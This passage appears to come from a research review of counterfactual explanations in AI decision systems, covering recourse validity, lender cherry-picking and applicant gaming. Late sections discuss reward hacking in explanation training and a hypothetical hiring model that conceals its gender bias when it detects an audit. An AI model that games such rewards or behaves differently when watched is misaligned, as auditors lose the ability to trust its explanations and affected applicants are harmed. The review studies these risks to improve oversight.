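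Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions mattered before training began. Training can change a model's decisions, so some labels may have become wrong, and part of the improvement may have come from decisions moving towards the labels. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied how much mismatch between labels and behavior the training can tolerate. They regenerated the labels at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behavior. When at least 70% matched, the model's explanations followed its current behavior more closely than its original behavior. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither well. Slightly outdated labels may therefore do little harm, but Cheah and colleagues did not measure how outdated theirs became.

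Planted hints are convenient for research because the experimenter knows what to remove, but success with them may not carry over to other influences. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that better reveals how they would answer related questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

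None of these four studies measured minimality. They tested whether a model could recognise or report that a particular factor mattered, but a change that removes a factor may be much larger than necessary. The studies of iFlip and MACRO measured how close edits stayed to the original, and Tabei measured the size of changes to records, but none of them compared these changes with the smallest one that would have worked. Only Doi and colleagues' one-word limit makes it possible to identify exactly minimal changes, and only if size is measured in words.

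### Can a model know itself better than an observer does?

A model could learn to predict its own decisions the way an outsider would, by studying examples of its past behavior. It might also have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same examples lacks. If it has no such access, another model could explain its decisions just as well.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They trained two models on examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model predicts its own behavior in new situations better than the second model predicts it, the examples alone can't explain the difference.

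Binder and colleagues asked models to predict simple properties of their own short answers. A model might read "1, 4, 6" and have to predict, without writing out any reasoning, whether the next number it would give was odd or even. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although both had trained on the same examples and GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. In another experiment, further training changed a model's behavior, and its predictions changed to match. However, models had difficulty predicting longer outputs such as stories.

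Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also found that Llama 3.1 8B generally explained itself better than other models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, explained it. They trained the models to describe the 8B model's internal features, to predict what would happen if someone replaced some of its activations, and to predict whether its answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were missing.

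The scores suggest that being the same model may matter less than being built alike. When describing internal features, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100. Two close relatives, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.9, but it had to read the smaller model's activations through a translation layer. With a better-prepared layer, it scored 74.1. The results on predicting the effect of missing text are more relevant to counterfactual explanations, because that task doesn't require passing activations to the explainer.

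Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other. Each model's predictions about itself were only as accurate as the other model's predictions about it.

| Study | What the models had to predict | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A simple property of a short answer | Yes |
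| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing part of the input | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of many kinds of edit on real conversations | No |

Other evidence is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's explanations of itself are more useful for predicting its decisions than explanations from outside models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models were no better at judging the randomness setting of their own outputs than that of other models' outputs.

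Later descriptions of Binder and colleagues' work can exaggerate the dispute. Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding no privileged access with planted hints, although its main result is a clear advantage on short answers. The two findings are compatible, since an advantage on one task need not extend to another. The results of Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because both compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that their more varied task needs more training data. A model may have to learn its general habits before any private information becomes useful, and it can learn them much faster when every question is about a hint.

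Answer length may also matter. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could predict itself by working out its answer internally and then reporting a property of it. This is plausible when the answer is a single number or letter, but much less so for the conversations in CHIVE, where the model would have to anticipate how often a behavior appears across many long and partly random responses.

If that explanation is right, the clinician's question is one of the more promising cases. "Would you rate this man as low risk at 125?" is about a one-word rating, which the model could work out internally before replying. A model trained to answer such questions accurately could compare 130, 125 and 120 without being run on any of them. But none of these studies trained a model on ratings close to its own decision boundary and then asked it for the smallest change.

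## If a person acts on the explanation, does the decision change?

A family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone is enough for a refusal. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma 4 12B generates an explanation that correctly states that the family's assets exceed the limit and cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse it again because of the home.

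The case comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a study of how 20 language models explain refusals. Written rules determine the decision and the model only explains it, so the results measure how well models turn rules into useful explanations. They are not evidence that a model can identify its own decision boundary.

### Why one true reason may not be enough

The family's explanation lacks recourse validity, meaning that no change to the facts it cites would flip the decision while the request stays the same. Keeping the request the same rules out advice to ask for something else. For example, one rule system in the study stops developers from starting new programs with special privileges but doesn't restrict updates to existing programs. "Make this an update" would get past the rule, but it wouldn't help a developer who needs a new program.

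Recourse validity depends on the reasons for the refusal. A reason, in this sense, is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are, with no unnecessary facts in the set. The family's refusal has two reasons of one fact each, its assets and its home. We can work out whether an explanation gives recourse by considering two possibilities:

- The explanation cites nothing from one of the reasons. A person who changes only the cited facts then leaves that reason fully in place, and it is enough for another refusal.
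- The explanation cites at least one fact from every reason. The facts that stay the same then don't include any complete reason, so they can't guarantee a refusal. Some new values for the cited facts must therefore lead to approval.

Let C be the set of cited facts that the person may change, and let R₁, …, Rₙ be the reasons. The explanation gives recourse exactly when C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i, meaning that C contains at least one fact from each reason. Such a set is called a hitting set. This result was already known in research on formal explanations, and Arunkumar V uses it to predict when a model's explanation will fail.

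For the family, R₁ = {assets} and R₂ = {home}. "Your assets are too high" includes nothing from R₂, and "you own a suitable home" includes nothing from R₁, so neither explanation gives recourse alone. An explanation that cites both facts does.

One reason can be enough to show a person how to change the decision when all the reasons share a fact. Suppose an office system stops anyone outside a project team from editing the team's confidential or archived files, and an employee outside the team tries to edit a file that is both. The two reasons for the refusal are {outsider, confidential} and {outsider, archived}. An explanation that gives either reason in full includes the fact that the employee is an outsider, and joining the team removes both reasons.

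One of the seven rule systems in the study resembles this example because its reasons all depend on the person's role, so any one of them gives recourse. In each of the other six, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons have no single reason that gives recourse.

### The shortest explanation and the smallest change

When a refusal has several independent reasons, any one of them fully answers "Why did you refuse me?", but the answer to "What would have to change?" must include at least one fact from every reason. The smallest valid change, counted in facts, is therefore the smallest hitting set, which contains two facts for the family and one for the employee. In the cases Arunkumar V tested, it averaged 1.9 facts for refusals with two reasons and 4.5 for those with four or more.

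The shortest true explanation is therefore too short to act on in most of these systems. But an explanation can also be too long. Listing every fact the person could change always gives recourse validity if recourse exists, but it offers almost no guidance. The language model's proposal of the largest house in the dataset, to ensure a higher predicted price, had a similar flaw.

For this reason, the study also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to at least one reason. Precision doesn't fully measure minimality. An explanation that cited the employee's team membership, the confidentiality and the archiving would have perfect precision, even though changing one of those facts is enough to flip the decision.

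### How often models' explanations give recourse

Arunkumar V wrote simplified versions of seven real rule systems as computer programs. Four govern access to documents, code and computing systems, and three determine eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. The study drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with a single reason from each system, 420 in total.

The models read the rules, the request and the decision, then explained the refusal in two to four sentences. The study scored 141,750 explanations, including those written under other versions of the instructions. A language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing them could reverse the refusal. The author also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels matched the automated verdict on recourse in 95% of cases.

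For refusals with several reasons, recourse validity ranged from 23% for Gemma 3 12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. All five commercial models, which the study calls frontier models, scored between 92% and 99%. The 11 smaller open models, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, scored between 23% and 70%.

Recourse validity fell as the number of reasons increased:

| Reasons for the refusal | Smaller open models | Same models, asked to name every rule | Frontier models | Average size of the smallest valid change |
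|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 1.0 fact |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% | 1.9 facts |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% | 2.9 facts |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% | 4.5 facts |

The last row covers only 34 cases, but for applicants with four or more obstacles, about one in six explanations from frontier models cited facts that the applicant could change in any way and still be refused. More reasoning helped some of these models more than others. On the same cases, a higher reasoning setting raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

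Four open models improved from 40–77% to 89–99% when they reasoned before answering. Mayne and colleagues had found no such benefit when models proposed changes to flip their own decisions. The likely reason for the difference is that these four models had the rules in front of them and could check each one, whereas nobody can give a model a written description of its own decision boundary. In support of this, Gemma 4 31B fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing, without the text of the rules.

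### Asking for every rule

Telling the models to name every rule that caused the refusal helped all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. Gemma 3 12B improved the most, from 23% to 84%. The 11 smaller open models also cited more facts, 4.6 on average instead of 3.3, and precision fell for ten of them. An applicant who reads the longer explanation is more likely to learn about every obstacle, but she may also spend time on something that makes no difference.

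Asking what the person would need to change was much less effective. It changed recourse validity by −6 to +2 percentage points in the three small models that Arunkumar V tested this way. These models did best when a program worked out all the reasons and put them in the request. Their explanations then gave recourse 95% of the time on average. An agency that already makes its decisions with a program could do the same.

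### Correct reasons and working advice

Someone who checked only whether the family's explanation was true would approve it. The study used AUROC to measure how much such checks miss. AUROC is the chance that a check scores a random explanation that gives recourse above a random one that doesn't. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For the smaller open models, checking whether the explanation included a true reason had an AUROC of 0.93 on refusals with a single reason, but 0.49 on refusals with several.

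Language models made the same mistake when Arunkumar V used them as judges. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. Those ratings identified the explanations that gave recourse only slightly better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62. When asked instead whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92. Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67, so the judge's ability matters as well as the question.

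Recourse validity is a weak standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would change the decision. Suppose the employee is told that she can't edit the file because she is an outsider and the file is confidential. This explanation has recourse validity because she could edit the file if she joined the team. But if she gets the file declassified instead, the system will refuse her again because the file is also archived.

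Arunkumar V therefore also tested advice exactly as the models wrote it. A language model extracted the changes that each explanation proposed, and the program applied them to the request. When three small models had to say what the person should change, their advice worked 17% to 21% of the time, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations had recourse validity. Among 13 models that addressed their explanations to the person making the request, advice worked 8% to 56% of the time, compared with recourse validity of 37% to 95%. Nobody checked the extraction by hand, so the figures for advice are less certain than those for recourse validity.

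Some applicants can't reverse a refusal by changing anything within their power. In the three sets of eligibility rules, this is true of between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons. Someone with a lifetime entry on a sex offender register, for example, can't qualify for public housing by selling a home. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how common such refusals are among real applicants. The study didn't measure whether models tell people when nothing they do will help.

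### Testing the conditions that a model gives for its own decisions

In other studies, the language model makes the decision as well as explaining it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests this on clinical trials, where a model reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient is eligible. For each patient it rejects, the test has five steps:

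1. Extract the obstacles that the model gave as its reasons.
2. Have another language model edit the record to remove those obstacles and change as little else as possible.
3. Have a further model check that the edit is realistic, removes the obstacles and adds no new ones.
4. Give the edited record to the original model.
5. Count whether it now accepts the patient.

The best of the ordinary language-model methods changed its decision in 65.0% of cases. It used GPT-4.1 with instructions to work through the eligibility criteria before deciding. Another method using GPT-4.1 changed its decision in 48.9% of cases, or 57.7% when the researchers explicitly asked it to list the changes that would make the patient eligible.

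The flip rate doesn't distinguish between two possible causes of a failure in this test. The explanation may be incomplete because it left out another reason the model rejected the patient, like the home in the housing case. Or it may be wrong about the model because the reason it gave had little to do with the decision.

The researchers' own system, VERDICT, avoids both problems by leaving the decision to a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions. The language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into those conditions. If the patient is rejected, the solver finds the fewest recorded facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. This answer is valid and minimal by that count, provided that the translation is right.

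In the same test, starting again from the edited text, VERDICT changed its decision in 84.3% of cases. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to errors in editing or translating the records. VERDICT's advantage is less certain than it looks from these figures. A clinician reviewed 118 edited records from all the methods and found 93 valid, including only 7 of VERDICT's 15. After the researchers corrected for this, VERDICT's estimated rate was 80.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 95%. That range includes the best ordinary method's estimate of 72.7%.

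### Would an irrelevant edit have done the same?

A decision may flip after an edit simply because the text changed. To test for this, Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used questions that offered four or six candidates, each with a short profile. The model chose one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what was missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then asked the question again after adding either a sentence that supplied the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

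One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* when Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, but not when he added one about Chilean football. The reason it gave therefore seems to have affected its choice. The new choice was still poor, because *The Hole in the Wall* wasn't one of the two films in the question.

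Results like this were uncommon. In about 380 cases with four candidates and three models, only the missing fact made the model switch to the edited candidate in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did in seven. The difference is statistically significant but is only about 5% of the cases. With six candidates, the counts were 32 and 15, and the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, too few to tell whether the effect exists.

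The clearest result was about the irrelevant sentence rather than the missing fact. In the experiment with six candidates, Rastogi also added the irrelevant sentence to the profile of a candidate that the model hadn't mentioned. In 36 cases, the model switched to the candidate with the added sentence only when that was the rejected candidate, and in nine cases only when it was the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate is often the model's second choice, so a smaller change may be enough to switch the decision to that candidate. The clinical trial test had no irrelevant edits for comparison, and some of its flips could have a similar cause.

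The control sentences also tended to read less naturally than the sentences that supplied the missing fact. In the third of cases where the two were closest in fluency, the main effect was weaker and no longer significant. In 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, the first version of his program for reading the models' answers mistook the candidate the model had just rejected for the model's choice. If he hadn't fixed this error, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

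The low rate of switching doesn't prove that the other stated reasons were false. Supplying a missing fact removes one objection to a candidate, but another candidate may still be better. A pilot study gave a stronger sign of unreliable explanations. About 32% of the specific complaints about a missing fact were wrong because the fact was already in the profile.

### Building the check into the system

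*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that sorts alerts about possible money laundering into those to dismiss, monitor or escalate. A language model gives its decision and cites the evidence for it, then proposes small changes to the case that should alter the outcome. The system uses these counterfactuals to check the explanation before anyone acts on it.

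A language model working alone found a successful change for 28% of alerts. This rose to 41% when it could retrieve relevant policies and customer records, and to 58% when the system also checked the proposed changes. A separate program, such as a set of rules or a simpler model, judges whether a change succeeds, and a large enough shift in its risk score counts as success. The figures therefore don't measure how often the language model's own decisions flip. The complete system also uses that program to screen its proposals, so part of its advantage comes from being judged by the same program.

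Torres and colleagues also ran a test that is more informative about the language model. They removed an important piece of evidence the model had cited, then checked whether it stopped citing that evidence and adjusted its explanation or decision as expected. It did so 39% of the time when working alone, 57% with retrieval and 76% in the complete system. They used synthetic data and didn't name the language models, so it is hard to know how well these results would apply to a bank.

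### People who follow only part of the advice

The tests so far change every cited fact at once. Real applicants may manage only some of the changes, or reapply before they have finished. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) studies what happens when they receive new advice after each attempt and repeat the process until they succeed.

If the advice always names the nearest valid change, a person who completes part of that change will be advised to finish it. Suppose the nearest change takes ten units of effort and every alternative takes at least 12. An applicant completes four units of the nearest one and has six left. Those four units can't have brought her more than four units closer to any alternative, so each is still at least eight away. The original change is still the nearest, so the advice stays the same. Zhou proves this for distance measures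 that add up the changes in each feature, provided that ties are always broken the same way.

Many practical methods don't reliably find the nearest change, and their advice can reverse after a person has partly followed it. In one of Zhou's examples, a lender would approve someone with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, or someone with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. An applicant has $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt. The method directs her to the larger pair of figures, and she gets halfway there, to $30,000 and $3,000. The method then directs her to the smaller pair, and going halfway returns her to where she started, so the cycle could repeat forever.

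Zhou also simulated applicants, using two real datasets and three search methods from the DiCE software. On census income data, applicants who completed 30% or 50% of the advice each time could need as much as 80% more total effort than those who followed the first advice completely. This happened when applicants received 20 suggestions and chose among them partly or entirely at random. Several suggestions give people a choice, but someone who picks a different goal after each refusal may undo earlier work. Zhou suggests that lenders let applicants disclose their previous applications, so that new advice can build on the old.

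On a German credit dataset, two of the three methods had the opposite result, and applicants who took smaller steps spent less effort in total. These methods often suggested changes well past the decision boundary, which left a safety margin, so people could succeed before they finished. An applicant who aims for £54,000 when £48,000 would be enough can stop at £50,000 and still get the loan.

*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) points out that the chance of a shortfall grows with the number of changes. If someone has a 90% chance of completing each change, she has a 66% chance of completing all four required changes. When a refusal has many independent reasons, the explanation is also more likely to omit one, and the applicant has more to do even if it is complete. People may also ignore the advice or go beyond it, and *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) includes both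 possibilities in its model of how applicants behave over time.

An applicant can even reach the target she was given and still be rejected because too many others reached theirs. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives the example of PhD admissions, where the number of places is limited. If a university has ten places and 50 rejected candidates reach the target it gave them, at least 40 will be rejected again. The paper's solution is to set targets that only some candidates can reach, so that everyone who reaches one gets a place. Each candidate then has to change more than she would if nobody else had received advice.

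## Can these explanations be gamed?

Advice can fail by accident, as when too many candidates reach the same target, but it can also mislead because somebody gains from it. A lender may want to hide what its model relies on, and an applicant may want the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. A language model has no stake in the loan, but training can reward it for explanations that pass a test without informing the reader.

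### A lender can choose among true explanations

Our 24-year-old applicant scored 38 points and needed 56. The lender's model adds a point for each year of age, a trait that many discrimination laws protect. Any one of three single-feature changes would have got her approved, not counting the implausible nine extra years in her job.

| Valid change | Distance | A respectable reason to choose it | What it tells the applicant |
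|---|---|---|---|
| 18 more years of age | 2.25 | It is the nearest plausible change | A 42-year-old with her finances would get the loan |
| £18,000 more income | 3.00 | It is the nearest change she can make | Her income is too low |
| £18,000 less debt | 3.60 | It has no side effects on other features | Her debt is too high |

Suppose a model rejects a woman's loan application, and being older, earning more or owing less would each have flipped the decision. All three explanations are true of the model, so a lender that wants to avoid a complaint about age can tell her only about income or debt. It can defend this by pointing out that she can't make herself older.

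The lender may hide the basis for a decision unintentionally. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that explanations designed around easy changes can conceal that a decision depended largely on race or another fixed trait, and can even convince people that the outcome was within their control. The actionability requirement makes advice useful, but it also removes the evidence that someone checking for discrimination would want.

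US credit law instead requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, usually no more than four. One officially suggested method compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, then reports the features on which she fell furthest below their average. This can reveal a factor that counted heavily against her even if she can't change it. But the reasons can be very vague. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether hers was too long or too short.

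Lenders also choose which outcome to explain. Suppose this lender charges 12% interest to applicants with at least 56 points and 7% to those with at least 66. If it tells our applicant to "earn £18,000 more", she can get the 12% loan by doing so, but she may never learn that earning £28,000 more would have got her the 7% loan. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose whichever outcome is most profitable to it. The lender also has discretion over how to measure distance. One lender's data might make a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income and another's to $10,000, so the two could name different nearest changes for the same person.

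### How much room there is to choose

A lender can get very different explanations without altering its model or data, simply by switching methods. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) compared ten counterfactual methods on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. One found no answer. By choosing among the methods, a lender could have brought any feature into this person's explanation. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2023) extends the comparison to multiple datasets and classifiers, and according to Goethals and colleagues it shows that a provider can often include or leave out a given feature at will.

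A provider can also keep one method and change its settings, or re-run a randomized method until it produces a convenient answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that this discretion is a serious problem whenever the two sides have opposing interests, because there is no principled way to choose among the counterfactuals. It matters less when they want the same thing, as when an engineer is debugging her own company's model and has no reason to hide the worst answer.

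These studies show that selective disclosure is easy, but not how often real lenders do it. Goethals and colleagues present providers' motives, such as avoiding blame or increasing profits, as possible scenarios.

### Why an auditor may not notice

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) precisely define cherry-picking in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A provider specifies its models, its methods for generating counterfactuals and a rule for ranking the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if the specified procedure could have produced a higher-ranked one.

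By this definition, minimality protects the applicant. If the lender has to give the smallest change, by a measure and tie-breaking rule that it fixed in advance, it can't choose which change to give. But the smallest change can be useless to the applicant. For ours, the smallest one-feature change was nine more years in her job.

It also disappears if the lender can choose the measure after seeing the candidates. In one of Hinns and colleagues' examples, a woman on €25,000 with a temporary job is refused a loan. The change that alters the fewest features is €3,000 more income and a different gender. The lender would rather send her a change that leaves gender alone, so it announces that it ranks changes by overall distance instead. The top-ranked change is now a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age. Overall distance is a standard measure, so the choice doesn't look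 suspicious.

Hinns and colleagues then used census income data to test whether an auditor could catch a dishonest provider. The provider ran DiCE, the method Mothilal and colleagues introduced, with ten random seeds to get up to ten candidate explanations for each person. It secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the nearest candidate, the auditor re-ran the procedure and found that some of the explanations were not the nearest. When the provider claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changed features, the auditor found no breach of that rule in the first ten cases but found eight in the first 100.

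Counting changed features makes cheating harder to spot because the counts are small whole numbers and candidates often tie. If 8% of cases would expose a provider, a random sample of ten cases contains none of them 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰ = 0.43). An auditor needs to sample 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Looking for suspiciously poor explanations doesn't work well either. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of DiCE runs, where one run in each pair could change any feature and the other could change only the non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average. DiCE stops at the first valid change it finds, so chance can outweigh the effect of hiding the sensitive features.

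An auditor who reproduces every explanation exactly still learns only that the stated procedure could have produced them. The provider may have tried 20 other procedures without mentioning any. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend settling the procedure before anyone sees the results. Their proposals include industry standards for measures and methods, random seeds that the provider doesn't choose, and disclosure of how much the provider searched. Barocas and colleagues would also require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and they suggest exploring a legal duty to explain in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

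Giving the applicant many explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, would leave the lender less discretion. But Barocas and colleagues note that enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model, which lenders want to prevent.

An auditor who is allowed to query the model doesn't have to rely on the explanation the lender chooses. To check whether the model uses age, she submits our applicant's record with the age changed to 42 and sees whether the decision flips. This test detects direct reliance on a trait, but not reliance through a proxy such as years in the job.

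Slack and colleagues showed that someone can also build the model itself to produce counterfactuals that mislead a fairness check. They suggest defending against this by adding random noise to the search's starting point, letting the search change fewer features, and using simpler models.

When a lender replaces its model, Ganesh and colleagues want it to pick a replacement under which its earlier advice still works. A lender that regretted its advice could instead pick an equally accurate model under which less of that advice works. This is only a possibility, but an applicant could hardly tell such a choice from a routine update.

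### Applicants who change the record but not the risk

A credit score is supposed to indicate how likely someone is to repay. Suppose the lender tells two applicants that they would be approved with £18,000 less debt. One works overtime and pays off £18,000. The other pays it off with a loan from an uncle, which doesn't appear on any credit record. Both now score 56 and the model approves both, so the explanation was valid each time, even though the second applicant still owes as much as before.

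The difference can determine whether the lender makes or loses money. Suppose it earns £1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses £9,000 on each one that isn't. Of every 100 applicants who reduce their debt, five fail to repay, and the lender makes 95 × £1,000 − 5 × £9,000 = £50,000. Of every 100 who only move their debt, 20 fail to repay, and the lender loses £100,000. If more than a third of the people who follow its advice only move their debt, the lender loses money on the group.

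Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of the problem that features don't correspond neatly to actions. A lender that recommends reducing debt has a particular way of doing so in mind, but the applicant may know an easier one.

Computer scientists call the study of such responses strategic classification. They model the situation as a game in which the lender first chooses a rule, and each applicant then changes her record if the loan is worth the money and effort this takes. A lender that anticipates this will choose a different rule. If anyone can hide £5,000 of debt without expense or effort, for example, the lender might raise the pass mark from 56 to 61. People who hide £5,000 then get the same decision they would have got under the old rule by reporting all their debts. Someone with 58 points who does report all her debts is rejected, although the old rule would have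 approved her.

Minimal explanations may make gaming easier. "You needed an income of £48,000" gives an honest applicant a clear goal, but also gives a dishonest one the exact figure to put on the form. A vague reason such as "insufficient income" is less useful to both.

### Choosing explanations that lead to real improvement

If people act on explanations, an organisation can take their likely responses into account when deciding what to tell them. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) look for the decision rule and set of explanations that together benefit the decision maker most. Even with a fixed rule, finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In experiments with synthetic data and real lending and credit card data, their algorithms found rules and explanations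 that did better than several alternatives.

The discretion that lets a lender hide age can also serve a good purpose. A lender might mention overtime rather than debt because extra earnings are harder to fake, and the applicant might benefit from that choice. But the explanation that is best for the lender may not be best for her.

Improvement-focused recourse is stricter because it recommends only changes that would make the person more likely to repay, as well as more likely to be approved. For the applicant who got a loan by claiming two more pets than she had, the advice "get two more pets" would be valid. If she really bought two hamsters, her application would also be honest. But buying them wouldn't make her more likely to repay, so improvement-focused recourse wouldn't recommend it.

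The requirement rules out some valid changes, so the recommended change can be larger than the minimal one. Applying it also requires a correct causal model of repayment. Barocas and colleagues make a similar point about the decision model, arguing that the only sure way to prevent gaming is to base decisions on features that help cause the outcome.

Not every strategic response is cheating. The applicant who worked overtime did so to raise her score, but both she and the lender gained, and recourse exists to make such responses possible.

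A purely cosmetic change is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a hiring model rejects an experienced programmer because her résumé describes a skill in words the model doesn't recognize. If an explanation leads her to use words it does recognize, her score rises while her ability stays the same. The new score is more accurate because her ability was already good enough. Whether a change counts as gaming therefore depends on whether it makes the score more or less accurate, not on whether the person made it just to raise the score.

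These arguments don't show how common harmful gaming is. Barocas and colleagues call for research that tracks what people do after receiving an explanation, including the steps that led earlier applicants to approval.

### Rewards that empty explanations can satisfy

Developers can train a language model to explain its decisions by rewarding edits that flip them, edits that are small, or both. The model can earn any of these rewards while revealing little about the decision. One example is the patient with a blood pressure of 135, whose rating actually switches at 125.

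| What training rewards | An empty way to earn the reward |
|---|---|
| Flipping the decision | Propose a pressure of 80 for every patient |
| Making a small edit | Propose 134, whether or not it works |
| Both | Add "A cardiologist has ruled out heart disease" |
| Both | Propose 130 and start rating patients as low risk at 130 |

A reward for both flips and small edits discourages the extreme answer and the trivial one, but not necessarily an edit that states the desired answer. The sentence about the cardiologist may well flip the rating, and because it is short compared with a long patient record, it could even be close to minimal by edit distance. But the clinician still wouldn't know which blood pressure would have changed the rating.

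The last row of the table describes a change in the decisions rather than the explanations. The same weights produce both, so training that alters one can alter the other. If the switching point is 125, the model's claim that 130 would have been low enough is false, but it becomes true if training moves the switching point to 130. The flip rate then rises, but patients with readings between 125 and 130 get a different rating for no medical reason.

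Researchers have seen some of these problems, though not always as a result of rewards. o3 answered with the largest house in the dataset in response to a request, not because it had been trained on flip rates. The closest evidence about rewards comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 8B. Removing the score for edit size led to larger edits, and removing the score for flips led to less valid ones. Both effects were much milder than giving one extreme answer for every case.

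Models have also written edits that state the answer when nothing rewarded them for it. In Deb Purkayastha and colleagues' study of medical exam questions, such edits made up more than one in nine attempts, though the models were only asked for a small and realistic change. Rewarding flips could make these edits more common unless the scoring also penalises them, as it did in that study. For tables, allowing changes only to certain fields, such as age and blood pressure, would rule them out, but free text has no such fields.

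The idea that training might shift a model's decisions to match its explanations is closer to conjecture. Such a shift may account for part of the improvement that Cheah and colleagues reported, since they checked for other shortcuts but didn't measure this one. Developers could test for it by keeping a copy of the model from before training. If the proposed edit flips the trained model's decision but not the original model's, training may have moved the decision boundary instead of improving the explanation. Developers could also compare the two models' decisions on unedited cases.

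### When the model suspects a test

A re-test is informative only if the model responds to the changed case as it would to a real one. If the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, it could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

Such suspicion is now common in some settings. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

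A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still decide as it otherwise would have. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit of its own model, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to suggest that awareness of being tested had affected a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The 43% figure does not come from a test of counterfactual explanations, so the effect of this awareness on flip rates is unknown.

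Suppose a hiring model favours men in ordinary use but ignores gender in applications it classifies as likely audits. It rejects a woman and explains that it would have accepted the same application from a man, which is true of its ordinary decisions. An auditor then changes the name to a man's and re-tests the application. The model classifies the re-test as a likely audit and rejects the application again, so the true explanation counts as invalid. If the model had said that gender made no difference, the re-test would have supported that false explanation.

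It also helps to re-test the original application unchanged. If the model now accepts it, something about the test conditions has changed the decision, and a flip on the edited version proves little. This check wouldn't expose the hiring model, which rejects the woman's application in both settings. In that case, it would be better to mix edited applications in with real ones in the same system, so that the model is less likely to treat them differently.

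Small, plausible edits also make a test harder for the AI to recognise. An application that differs from a genuine one only in the name looks like any other, but one that describes a 24-year-old with 11 years in the same job is much easier to spot.

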